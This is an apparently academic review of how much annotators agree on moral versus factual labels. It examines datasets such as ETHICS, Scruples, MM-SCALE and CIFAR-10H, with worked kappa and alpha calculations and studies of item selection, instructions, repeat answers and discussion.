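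The commonsense part of ETHICS also includes about 11,000 longer scenarios, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) traces to AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered these too. *Scruples* (2020) describes a dataset of 32,766 similar real-life anecdotes, with 626,714 judgments from members of the online community where people posted them. The dataset keeps the spread of opinion by recording how many people gave each verdict on each anecdote, as an estimate of the probability that a community member holds that view.

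These votes also have limits. Anecdotes received about 19 judgments on average, but the median is only eight because some stories attracted many more. With eight voters, the verdict would be unanimous about one time in six even if a fifth of the community would dissent. Forum members can usually read earlier replies before adding their own, so their votes are probably not independent. The stories are also an unusual sample, because people tend to ask for a verdict when they are in doubt or have been accused, and seldom about clear cases.

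For *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), annotators in the United States and Britain looked at an image of an everyday situation, read several actions a person might take in it, and rated each from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (morally acceptable). The dataset has 21,977 actions, nearly all with three ratings. The researchers did not drop any for having widely spread ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scales was 0.74. The standard deviation of the ratings for an action averaged 0.68, which is between that of the ratings 3, 4, 4 and that of 3, 4, 5. Annotators therefore tended to be about a point apart, and few would have taken opposite sides on a typical action.

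The images supplied details that the written descriptions of the actions left out. Accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger sounds risky, but annotators rated it as neutral when the image showed an overheated person in a public place in daylight and the stranger looking concerned. They rated pressing someone to drink from an opened bottle as clearly worse, whatever the image showed. Some disagreement over short written scenarios may come from people imagining different surroundings, and a shared image reduces that disagreement.

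The annotation software may have raised agreement a little. An AI model also rated each action, and if its rating differed from the annotator's by at least a point, the software prompted the annotator to confirm the answer. This happened for 24% of the actions, but annotators changed their rating for only 366, or 1.7% of the total. The choice of actions, which ranged from returning stolen goods to coercing someone, probably affected agreement more.

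Agreement can be far lower on more contentious material. In *That is Unacceptable*, Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025) asked students, activists and AI researchers to rate how unacceptable they found YouTube comments about six celebrity scandals. The alpha was only 0.222.

### Choosing in a dilemma

In a dilemma, an annotator has to choose between options that all have drawbacks. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not save everyone. *Scruples* includes 10,000 simpler dilemmas alongside its anecdotes.

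Annotators who would give the same verdict on each option may still disagree when forced to choose between them. Two annotators might both think that the daughter may read the letters and that she may also leave them alone. Asked which is better, one may choose reading the letters and the other respecting her father's privacy, perhaps without feeling strongly about it. A forced choice can also hide disagreement, because someone who thinks both options are terrible may choose the same one as someone who thinks both are fine.

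Agreement scores behave oddly on dilemmas. If a share *p* of a large group chooses one option, the chance that two people agree is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If the order of the options is random, chance agreement over the whole dataset is one half. When every dilemma splits people in the same proportions, kappa is therefore

κ = 2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] − 1 = (2*p* − 1)²

| Split on every dilemma | Raw agreement | Kappa |
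|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| 50 to 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If 60% of people favoured one option in each dilemma, kappa would be almost the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. With enough voters, however, the same option would win each dilemma every time researchers repeated the study. A low kappa on dilemmas means that one person's choice is a poor guide to another's, but a large group may still have a stable preference.

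Ratings can also serve as a rough substitute for choices. Park and colleagues compared pairs of actions for the same image. They used two annotators' ratings to decide which action was more acceptable, then checked whether the third annotator had rated the two actions in the same order. The third annotator did so 71.8% of the time, with ties counting as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The comparison included only pairs whose average ratings were at least a point apart, which excluded the closest calls. The result is weaker than an alpha of 0.74 might suggest, partly because two people's ratings are an unreliable standard. The annotators also rated each action separately and could give both a 5, so they never had to choose between them.

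### How far the choice of items explains the range

The studies differ in too many ways for their scores to be ranked, but the table shows that agreement varies closely with the choice of items.

| Source | Task | People per item | How the researchers chose items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoover and colleagues | Name moral themes in tweets | 3 or more | Mostly tweets with moral wording | Low kappa, high adjusted kappa |
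| Becker and colleagues | Say whether a passage moralises | 5 | Passages with a moral word, half of them moralising | Kappa a little over 0.5 |
| Allein and colleagues | Say whether an implied trait is good or bad | About 5 | Sentences in which most earlier readers saw a judgment | Alpha 0.354 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Give a verdict | Several | Clear cases, minus those with low agreement | High by design |
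| Park and colleagues | Rate an action | 3 | Everyday actions of widely varying acceptability | Alpha 0.74 |
| Lo and colleagues | Rate a comment | About 6 | Random comments on six scandals | Alpha 0.222 |

Park and colleagues' data show directly how the selection of items affects agreement, because the annotators and the question stay the same while the items change. When the researchers left out the 10% of actions with the most widely spread ratings, the share of pairs that the remaining annotator put in the same order rose from 71.8% to 74.7%. Leaving out 20% raised it to 77.9%, and leaving out every action with a standard deviation above 1 raised it to 79.9%. Some of this rise is automatic, since the removed actions are the ones on which somebody's rating was far from the others'. ETHICS also excludes scenarios with low agreement.

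Researchers can also change alpha without removing any disputed items, by including more easy ones. On a numerical scale, alpha is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items:

α ≈ *V*(between items) / [*V*(between items) + *V*(within items)]

Suppose that people's ratings of any one item have a variance of 0.5. If the items range from kindness to cruelty and their average ratings have a variance of 1.4, alpha is 0.74. If the items are all moderately rude comments and their average ratings have a variance of 0.14, alpha is 0.22. People disagree equally about each item in both cases, but alpha is lower in the second because the items differ less from one another. This could account for the whole gap between Park and colleagues' result and Lo and colleagues', but the two studies also used different scales and different kinds of annotator, which may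 explain some of it.

The choice of items explains only part of the disagreement. Becker and colleagues' students and experts read the same 150 passages, yet the experts found moralising about one and a half times as often as the students did. Allein and colleagues chose sentences in which people had already seen a judgment, but new readers often saw none. Both tasks required people to interpret a text, and in both, the annotators' training or the lack of context probably mattered as much as the choice of items.

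Nearly everyone agrees on the moral labels of scenarios that were filtered for consensus, but some passages split five trained readers three to two, and dilemmas may divide people evenly. The amount of disagreement in a dataset depends heavily on whether its makers were looking for clear cases or hard ones. None of these researchers drew a random sample of the moral questions that people face, and it is hard to say what such a sample would contain. People would agree unanimously about most everyday acts, such as paying for lunch, but few would think to ask whether those acts are right.

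## Comparing factual and moral labels on equal terms

Agreement scores for moral labels depend heavily on which items the researchers chose, and so do scores for labels on photographs and sentences. A fair comparison also has to account for the number of options, the mix of answers and the wording of the question.

The table lists several studies of photographs, sentences and moral questions, including two in which people gave verdicts. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked people whether Twitter posts were hateful. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) had annotators choose between two actions in everyday dilemmas.

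| Source | Task | Options | People per item | How the researchers chose items | Raw agreement | Kappa or alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peterson and colleagues | Name the thing in a small photograph | 10 | 47 to 63 | A whole test set | Above 0.8 | Kappa at least 0.78 |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Say which of two labels fits a photograph | 4 | 2 or more | Almost half flagged as suspicious | 0.77 | |
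| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | Say what a sentence implies | 3, several allowed | 4 | Pairs that had split earlier annotators | | Alpha 0.35 |
| Becker and colleagues | Say whether a passage moralises | 2 | 5 | Passages with a moral word | 0.80 | Kappa a little over 0.5 |
| Park and colleagues | Rate an action | 5 | 3 | Everyday actions of widely varying acceptability | | Alpha 0.74 |
| Lo and colleagues | Rate a comment | A scale | About 6 | Random comments on six scandals | | Alpha 0.222 |
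| Röttger and colleagues | Say whether a post is hateful | 2 | 20 | Posts that had split earlier annotators | 0.74 | Kappa 0.20 |
| Shafiei and colleagues | Choose in a dilemma | 2 | 3 | Everyday dilemmas | 0.65 to 0.69 | Kappa 0.32 to 0.36 |

Some cells are blank because few studies report both kinds of score. The figures for Peterson and colleagues are minimums calculated from the spread of the votes.

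In the last column, levels of agreement on factual and moral labels overlap. People who rated everyday actions agreed almost as much as those who named blurry animals, and people who judged what a sentence implies agreed about as little as those who chose in a dilemma. The column also mixes different measures of agreement. Park and colleagues' alpha treats ratings of 4 and 5 as a small disagreement, while kappa would count them as a full one.

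### What lopsided labels do to kappa

Guo's comparison of ReImageNet with ReaL, the relabelling by Beyer and colleagues, shows how far kappa can fall below raw agreement. Of 48,912 original labels, both projects call 3,008 wrong and 39,054 right, while ReImageNet alone calls 2,402 wrong and ReaL alone 4,448. Kappa then takes three steps:

1. Raw agreement is (3,008 + 39,054) / 48,912, or 0.860.
2. The two relabellings together gave 97,824 answers, of which 12,866 were "wrong", a share of 0.132. The agreement to expect by chance is 0.132² + 0.868², or 0.771.
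3. Kappa is (0.860 − 0.771) / (1 − 0.771), or 0.39.

Two projects that assigned "right" and "wrong" at random at these rates would agree 77% of the time. If half of ImageNet's labels had been wrong, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which labels are wrong. Only 56% of the labels judged wrong in ReImageNet are also judged wrong in ReaL, and 40% of those judged wrong in ReaL are also judged wrong in ReImageNet. The 86% agreement comes mostly from photographs whose labels are clearly correct.

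The kappa of 0.39 measures agreement between two relabelling projects, not between two people looking at a photograph. Each project merged or checked several people's work, which should remove some individual mistakes and raise agreement. The projects also followed different rules about which classes to consider and how to record doubt, which lowers agreement even where people saw the same things. The figure could therefore be higher or lower than the kappa for two viewers following one set of rules.

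When one label is much more common than the other, raw agreement and kappa can also rank two datasets in opposite orders. Röttger and colleagues' annotators, who labeled Twitter posts, agreed more often than Shafiei and colleagues' annotators, who judged dilemmas (0.74 against about 0.66), but their kappa was lower (0.20 against 0.32). These scores imply that one of the two labels got only about a fifth of the answers on the Twitter posts, so chance agreement was about 0.67. On the dilemmas, people chose the two options about equally often, so it was about 0.50. Whether people disagreed more about the posts or the dilemmas therefore depends on which score is used.

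### The number of options

Suppose annotators recognise the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise guess. Two annotators will both recognise it 64% of the time. In the other 36% of cases, at least one is guessing, and how often they agree depends on the options the guesser is choosing between.

| Options | What a guesser chooses between | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both | 0.82 | 0.64 |
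| 10 | All ten | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 10 | The right answer and one look-alike | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The annotators are equally good in every row. Raw agreement falls as the list of labels gets longer, and kappa corrects for this as long as guessers pick evenly from the whole list. But people who are unsure about a blurry cat usually hesitate between "cat" and "dog". With ten labels, kappa is still calculated using a chance agreement of one in ten, so ruling out "truck" raises their score.

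CIFAR-10H looks better than a question with two answers would because people can easily rule out most of its labels, such as "truck" for a photo of a cat. A person who has to call an act "acceptable" or "wrong" has no such option to rule out. A long list helps only if most of its options are obviously wrong for any given item, so ImageNet's list, with its many dog breeds, helps much less.

### How the choice of items affects factual labels

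*MM-SCALE* showed that agreement on moral ratings rises when researchers drop the most disputed actions. Guo demonstrates the same effect on a much larger scale with VQA v2, a mostly factual dataset of questions about pictures. Ten people answered each question, and the dataset's makers recorded the most common answer as the official one. Guo calls an official answer disputed if fewer than half of them gave it.

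In a sample of 50,000 questions about pictures, 19% of the official answers were disputed, meaning they lacked majority support. Guo then kept only the questions that AI models got wrong, as the makers of difficult benchmarks often do. With one model as the filter, typically 44% of the remaining answers were disputed. This rose to 59% with three models and 66% with all six, though the people and their answers stayed the same. A researcher collecting hard questions about pictures could therefore end up with a dataset in which about two-thirds of the official answers are disputed.

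Selection can also lower disagreement. AdVQA, another set of questions written to fool AI models, had only 10.5% disputed answers. Guo had expected more than in VQA v2, and later suggested that the rate was lower because AdVQA's makers had removed questions that annotators judged invalid.

The same thing happens even when people name digits. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compares people's answers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on a second set of digit images. People had almost no uncertainty about most MNIST images but were unsure about many more images in the second set. The study's agreement score (alpha) also excludes answers in which an annotator marked more than one digit, so it leaves out some cases where people could not decide.

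Several rows in the table come from items that researchers picked because people had disagreed about them. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. If a share *p* of people would call a post hateful, the chance of a two-to-one split is 3*p*(1 − *p*). That is 75% for a post that divides people evenly and 14% for one that divides them 95 to 5, so an evenly divided post was about five times as likely to qualify. Röttger and colleagues also recruited equal numbers of men and women, expecting this to increase disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used sentence pairs on which earlier annotators had split three to two.

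Nobody filtered the CIFAR-10H pictures in this way. *CROWDLAB* (2022), which describes a method for merging several annotators' labels, calls agreement on the full dataset "unrealistically high" for a typical labelling project, and uses a subset named Hardest for its main test. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* also objects that the makers of CIFAR-10H used controls that reduced human error. So the first row of the table covers relatively easy factual labelling, while the row for hateful posts covers hard cases for its subject.

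### Asking for an opinion or for the application of a rule

Röttger and colleagues distinguish two ways to write instructions. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own view, as a survey does. Prescriptive instructions ask them to apply one view that the researchers have written down, whether or not they share it. Disagreement under prescriptive instructions is a problem for the researchers to fix, because it shows that annotators misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap. Under descriptive instructions, disagreement may be a real difference in belief or a slip, and the agreement score does not distinguish them.

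Researchers randomly assigned 60 people in Britain to three groups of 20. All of them labelled the same 200 posts in the same order.

| Question | Guidance | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 0.739 | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 0.937 | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 0.725 | 0.15 |

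All the groups labeled the same posts with the same options, so the choice of items cannot explain the gap in agreement. The mix of answers cannot explain it either, since one of the two labels got roughly a fifth of the answers in every group. The wording of the question made little difference. People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their opinions, and the two groups disagreed about much the same posts. The detailed guidelines raised agreement from about 0.2 to 0.78.

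That is roughly the minimum kappa for naming animals in CIFAR-10H, even though the researchers picked these posts because people disagreed about them. The 20 people with guidelines agreed about what counted as hate under those guidelines, much as ReImageNet's annotators agreed that a toy gun counts as a gun. This doesn't show that they agreed about hate itself, because the researchers asked them to set aside their own feelings and did not record them.

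The experiment suggests that annotators of moral datasets who are given a brief definition and asked to be objective will largely give their own opinions anyway. Rules that prevent this can be very long. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages, whereas CIFAR-10H needed only ten common nouns because its annotators already agreed on how to use them.

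All of Röttger and colleagues' groups judged whether posts were hateful, so the experiment can't show whether guidelines would help as much with a factual task. Guidelines do help with some factual tasks; for example, Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that detailed instructions raised agreement among machine translation annotators. To compare factual and moral labels fairly, researchers would need to give annotators the same level of instruction for both.

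### Different questions about the same dilemmas

Shafiei and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, though this was not their main aim. Their main study tests whether language models treat people less fairly when the models must infer a person's gender and race from a puzzle. To score the models, they had three annotators answer questions about the same 100 dilemmas, adapted from the existing DailyDilemmas collection.

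In one of them, a teacher has seen a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students. The teacher can stay silent or report it. The person described is the friend. Staying silent is better for the friend, but most annotators chose reporting.

| What annotators recorded | Options | Raw agreement between pairs | Kappa | Unanimous dilemmas out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described | 2 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.92 | 94 |
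| Whether the description of the person is good, bad or neutral | 3 | 0.83 to 0.89 | 0.71 | At least 79 |
| Which option to follow, from the dilemma alone | 2 | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.32 | 49 |
| Which option to follow, after reading the consequences | 2 | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.36 | 52 |

The last column can be calculated from the pairwise figures. When three people choose between two options, either all three agree or two agree against one, so the number of agreeing pairs determines the number of unanimous dilemmas.

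The paper describes the second row inconsistently. According to the main text, annotators recorded whether the person plays a good, bad or neutral role, but under the written guidelines they were to look at the wording, so "poor", for example, would count as negative. The 0.71 therefore probably measures agreement about the tone of a phrase, which is closer to a linguistic label than to a moral one.

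The contrast between the first row and the last two is the most useful result. Kappa was 0.92 for what benefits somebody and about a third for what to do. The problems with the larger table can't explain this gap, because the same people answered about the same texts, with two options each time and a fairly even mix of answers. The two questions were also distinct, because in 64 of the dilemmas the person described plays a bad role and the right action is not the one that benefits them.

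After annotators read what would happen under each option, the number of unanimous dilemmas rose only from 49 to 52. This is a weak test of whether more information settles moral disagreement, because the annotators had already given an answer and the consequences were only a sentence or two long. But the result is consistent with the boating example, where more context did not lead people to agree on what a sentence meant.

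The study is also limited by having only three annotators, and its question about benefit may have been too easy. Before naming the better option for the person, annotators had columns for marking each option as good, neutral or bad for that person, and those marks would nearly settle the answer. A harder factual question about the same dilemmas, such as whether the friendship would recover within a year, might have divided the annotators as much as the decision did.

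Using the same items does not remove the effect of selection, either. The original collection consists of hard decisions, which were not chosen for being unclear about who benefits. Another collection could contain cases where people agree on what to do but disagree about who benefits. For example, people might agree on whether to tell a man that his late wife had been unfaithful, but disagree about whether the truth would be good for him. The gap between 0.92 and 0.32 shows that people can agree about the facts of a case and still disagree about the decision, but it does not measure how much more divisive decisions are in general.

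### Describing a thing or judging that it breaks a rule

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, kept the facts and the rule fixed and changed only whether people were asked to judge a violation. They invented four codes, each forbidding three features. The pet code for an apartment building, for example, prohibited dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The other codes covered clothing at an office or school, school meals and comments on an online forum.

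Each code had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people on Mechanical Turk labelled each one in each version of the task. In the descriptive version, people who had not seen the code marked which of the three features were present, and the researchers counted an answer as a violation if it included any feature. In the normative version, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their answer. Since the code consists only of these features, the two versions should logically give the same result.

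People were less likely to find a violation when they judged one directly. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets. People judging violations also marked 11 of the 12 features less often.

The researchers also tested each item separately. The two versions gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Chance alone could produce the result for comments, since the test allows up to 5% false positives. Among meals on which at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed, the share with a significant difference rose to 63%.

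To test whether the gap arose because the people judging violations knew more about the setting, the researchers ran a third version that asked about features but mentioned the purpose, for instance that the dogs should suit small indoor spaces. The gap remained. Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it broke it, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the reasons before the verdict.

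Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Wrongly calling a medium-sized dog a violation might lead to its owner losing a home, whereas wrongly calling it "large" only misdescribes it. Part of the gap may also arise because the descriptive version counts a violation if any of three features is ticked. Someone who wrongly ticks each feature 5% of the time will end up with a violation 14% of the time. This cannot explain the whole gap, because people asked to judge violations also ticked the individual features less often.

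The gap matters for building moral labels from factual ones. Models trained on the descriptive labels found more violations than people did, and their accuracy fell by as much as it would if 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted.

The experiment is less informative about morality than the paper's title suggests, because a "violation" here is not the annotator's own moral verdict. A person can agree that a dog breaks the pet code and still think the code is silly. Different people also answered the two versions, which is reasonable for measuring an average but cannot show whether any individual would switch answers.

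A shift in the average also doesn't show whether people disagree more when they judge violations. If 50% of them find a violation from the features and 30% find one when judging directly, raw agreement rises from 0.50 to 0.58. If the shares are 80% and 60%, it falls from 0.68 to 0.52. Giving the benefit of the doubt could therefore raise agreement on some items and lower it on others, and the main text of the paper has no kappa or alpha that would show which effect was larger.

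## Testing whether disagreement is error, ambiguity or a difference between people

Ten annotators can split eight to two on whether a blurred photo shows a cat, or on whether a daughter was wrong to read her father's letters, and the agreement score does not show why. Such a split could have at least four causes, and each needs a different test.

| Cause | Example | Test | What happens if this is the cause |
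|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Someone means "cat" and clicks "dog" | Ask the same person again | Dissenters often change their own answers |
| Missing evidence | The picture is blurred, or the story leaves out why the daughter was worried | Supply the evidence | Most people come to agree |
| An unclear category | Nobody has said whether a toy gun is a gun | Let people talk, or write a definition | People find that they meant different things |
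| Differing standards | One person puts privacy first and another puts protection first | Compare answers by group or outlook | Answers stay the same and often follow people's background or values |

The tests overlap. An annotator who can't make out the cat in an image has to guess, and may guess differently next week, so missing evidence can look like a slip. Annotators who talk to each other may share facts as well as clarify what a word means. The evidence for differing standards is partly that the first three remedies have failed. It is stronger if answers also vary with people's country, politics or moral views, though a person can hold a stable view that none of their groups shares.

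These tests require records that a majority vote discards: who gave each answer, whether they would give it again, and why. Researchers who keep such records often speak of "human label variation", a term from a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank that doesn't assume that anyone made a mistake. Even when a dataset includes reasons, they may not be the annotators' own. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) point out in *In the Eye of the Beholder* that an early collection of explanations for SNLI's labels came from people other than those who had chosen the labels, so it can't show why a particular annotator dissented.

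### Asking the same person twice

The most developed version of the repeat test is in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). They wanted to find each annotator's stable answer, the label that person would give most often if asked the same question many times without remembering earlier answers. Their main example is a dataset from Google's Jigsaw unit, in which annotators judged whether online comments were toxic. The dataset has 1.8 million comments with four to ten annotators each, and it happens to include 100,696 repeat answers.

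The method has four steps:

1. Measure how often people contradict themselves. Suppose a person departs from their stable answer a share *f* of the time. With two options, their answers on two occasions will differ if exactly one of them is a departure, which happens at a rate *r* = 2*f*(1 − *f*). Solving for *f* gives *f* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2. Few people labelled the same comment more than twice, so the researchers pooled comments that had divided annotators to a similar degree. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *f* 0.176.
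2. Remove the departures from the votes. If a share *p* of annotators chose a label from a list of *K*, the corrected share is *p*\* = max(*p* − *f*/(*K* − 1), 0) / (1 − *K f*/(*K* − 1)).
3. Draw about ten labels for each item at random from the corrected shares.
4. Score an ideal program, one that always gives the majority label, against these draws. No program that has to give a single answer per item can do better.

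If six annotators call a comment toxic and four do not, step 2 turns the 60–40 split into (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or 65–35. The annotators' inconsistency made the comment look slightly more disputed than it was, but about a third of them still hold the minority view and would probably give the same label again.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to two factual tasks and three that call for a judgment about people or content. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows the share of dissent from the majority label that the correction removed.

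| Task | Average *f* | Source of *f* | Ideal program on raw labels | Ideal program on corrected labels | Dissent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.122 | Repeat answers | 0.697 (ROC AUC) | 0.734 (ROC AUC) | |
| Credibility of articles | 0.302 | Patterns in answers | 49.1% | 62.6% | 27% |
| Adult content on web pages | 0.054 | Repeat answers | 79.1% | 79.5% | 2% |
| Which meaning a word has | 0.100 | Patterns in answers | 98.7% | 99.7% | 77% |
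| CIFAR-10H photographs | 0.114 | Patterns in answers | 90.1% | 91.1% | 10% |

ROC AUC is the chance that a program ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Programs that detect toxic comments had scored 0.95 when graded on majority labels. The ideal program's corrected recall was 0.494, which means that more than half of the stable "toxic" answers were for comments that most people did not call toxic.

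So the factual tasks end up near the top, and the others stay well below it even after the correction. Gordon and colleagues conclude that engineers who treat toxicity like object recognition rely on "a natural but misleading analogy". This is a direct objection to the comparison argument, but the evidence for it is uneven because the two factual tasks are easy and the study did not include NLI. The pair about the parachute divided 100 people evenly, so an ideal program could satisfy only half of them, just as it could on an evenly divided comment.

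The photograph and word-meaning datasets also contain no repeat answers, so the researchers estimated *f* with a technique from film recommendation. It predicts each annotator's answers from those of people with similar records and counts the answers it gets wrong as departures. This works if people fall into groups, but a lone annotator with a steady, unusual view looks inconsistent. For adult content, the technique gave an estimate of 0.226, while repeat answers gave 0.054. For toxic comments, the two estimates were closer, at 0.163 and 0.122.

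The formula also suits CIFAR-10H poorly because it assumes that a departure is equally likely to land on any of the other labels, so that someone who misjudges a cat is as likely to say "truck" as "dog". With ten labels and an *f* of 0.114, it subtracts only 1.3 percentage points for each wrong label. A picture with 80% of its votes for "cat" and 20% for "dog" is corrected only to 81–19. The method would leave most of the disagreement over a blurry cat in place even if everyone who said "dog" would say "cat" the next day. The small correction for CIFAR-10H is therefore weak evidence of how steady people's answers to the photographs are.

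For toxic comments, Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times. They treated each person's most common answer as the stable one. People departed from it about 10% of the time, close to the method's estimate of 11%. But correcting single answers closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy computed from those answers and accuracy computed from the stable ones. The method seems to measure inconsistency fairly well but to remove only some of its effects.

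### How steady moral judgments are

Data on how people answer the same plainly moral question more than once come mostly from psychology. A common test is the sacrificial dilemma, in which a person can save five people by causing the death of one. In one experiment, 288 people, nearly all of them British, rated six of these dilemmas on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They rated the same six again about a week later, with the characters' names changed to make their first answers harder to remember.

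Ratings changed in 49% of cases, by nearly two points on average. Many of these changes only made a verdict stronger or weaker, but in 14% of cases people crossed the midpoint and reversed their verdict (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma). The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* also compared the dilemmas with the items on two moral questionnaires and found all three about equally stable.

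Gordon and colleagues' formula puts the reversals on sacrificial dilemmas on the same scale as the other labels. An *r* of 0.14 gives an *f* of about 0.08, with a range of 0.04 to 0.11 across the six dilemmas. This estimate is rough because it ignores people who moved onto or away from the midpoint. But 0.08 falls between the figures for adult content (0.05) and toxic comments (0.12), so moral verdicts do not seem unusually unsteady or unusually firm.

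An *f* of 0.08 is also far too small to explain a close split. If everyone had the same stable opinion about a dilemma but departed from it 8% of the time, the votes would divide 92 to 8. Correcting a 60–40 split for such departures would change it to about 62–38. So when people are closely split on moral questions like these, nearly all of the disagreement is between people who would each repeat their own answer.

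The people who changed their answers had mostly not reasoned their way to new ones. A third round, a week after the second, included 241 of the participants. Those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again, whereas a considered change of mind would be expected to last. Only 16% reported changing their minds about any dilemma because they had thought about it or discussed it, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Unstable moral answers therefore look more like guesses by people who can't quite decide than like considered changes of mind.

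*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* objects that surveys meant to teach an AI system its stakeholders' moral preferences almost always ask each person only once. It cites Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, who found that answers to sacrificial dilemmas change over time. One answer per person is enough to estimate how a group divides, but on questions like these it will misreport about one person in twelve.

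No one seems to have run the equivalent experiment for the other labels, which would mean showing the same people the CIFAR-10H pictures or the ChaosNLI sentence pairs again a week later. The closest thing for NLI is the second round in which Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators rejected 15% of the labels, but by then they had read one another's reasons.

### Adding information

If missing evidence causes a disagreement, supplying it should make people agree more. Adding the surrounding paragraphs did not do this for NLI, but those paragraphs were not chosen to address the disputed point. Riedler and colleagues tried evidence that is harder to dismiss. SNLI's premises are image captions, so they replaced each caption with the photograph it described.

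The study used 225 pairs of captions and hypotheses that SNLI lists as neutral. Five annotators judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph. Each time, they chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 6 and explained their choice. A photograph shows much that a caption leaves out, so one would expect it to settle many of the disagreements.

| What happened to the five answers | Pairs |
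|---|---|
| They became less divided | 63 |
| They became more divided | 85 |
| They were equally divided, but over different labels | 22 |
| All five moved together to a new label | 27 |
| Nothing changed | 28 |

Average entropy was 0.47 bits for the captions and 0.54 for the photographs, a difference small enough to be chance. The counts make the photographs look worse than they were, because the annotators had been unanimous about 105 of the captions and disagreement on those pairs could not fall any further. The photographs reduced disagreement for 63 of the 120 captions that had divided the annotators, but they also created disagreement about pairs on which everyone had agreed. That makes sense if a caption that omits something gives everybody the same reason to say "neutral", whereas a photograph gives them details to interpret. For example, a caption that mentions a man on a bench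 leaves open whether he is waiting for a friend, but the photograph may show him glancing at his watch, which some annotators could take as a sign that he is.

The annotators' reasons and confidence help identify the kind of disagreement. When annotators split three to two, their average confidence was still about 4.7 out of 6, compared with 5.4 on unanimous pairs. Most people on divided pairs were therefore fairly sure of their answers, which suggests competing readings more than shared hesitation between the two labels. Agreement on a label can also hide disagreement. In 157 of the 850 cases the researchers examined, an annotator gave the same label to the caption and the photograph for different reasons.

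There is less evidence on moral labels. In Shafiei and colleagues' dilemmas, reading the consequences of each option barely raised the number of unanimous verdicts. Nobody seems to have shown the CIFAR-10H annotators sharper versions of the same photographs, perhaps because the result looks too obvious to test.

### Letting people talk

Discussion can clear up more than one cause of disagreement at once. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested discussion on two tasks that they expected to differ. In one, people judged whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic, with no definition of sarcasm. In the other, people judged whether a sentence stated that a particular person had lived or died in a particular place, with an official definition of each relation.

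The study recruited 316 people on Mechanical Turk. They first labelled the texts alone, and the system then put them into groups of three with one dissenter in each. The members discussed the text in two rounds of online chat and gave their final answers privately. They could choose either label or "irresolvable", so nobody had to pretend to agree. The researchers analysed 308 discussions after removing groups that had lost too many people.

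As expected, people disagreed more about sarcasm at first, with an average entropy of 0.85 bits per text compared with 0.61 for the sentences about places. They also expected different obstacles:

| Reason people gave for expected disagreement | Sentences about places | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 49% | 4% |
| Contradictory evidence in the text | 18% | 43% |

After the discussions, 43% of those who had discussed sarcasm blamed an unclear definition, compared with 28% for the other task.

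The reasons people gave for a dispute predicted whether they would resolve it. If everyone in a group put the dispute down to personal taste, the odds of resolving it were about nine times lower than if nobody did. The odds were about four times lower for an unclear definition, and the same for contradictory evidence. The task itself did not predict resolution. Once the researchers took the reasons into account, the sarcasm groups were slightly more likely to agree, though the difference could be chance. These results support sorting disputes by cause instead of by subject. However, people chose their reasons after the discussion, and a group that has just failed to agree may be inclined to call the matter one of taste.

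Discussion also made people more accurate, at least for the 25 sentences about places that had a known answer. People who only looked at a sentence again did no better, and neither did people who learned that others disagreed with them. Groups that began with two people on one side ended up with the majority's original answer about half the time, so members were not simply giving in to the larger side. A 50-cent bonus offered to groups that agreed on the correct answer slightly complicates these results. Few of the texts had a correct answer on record, so this was close to paying people to agree.

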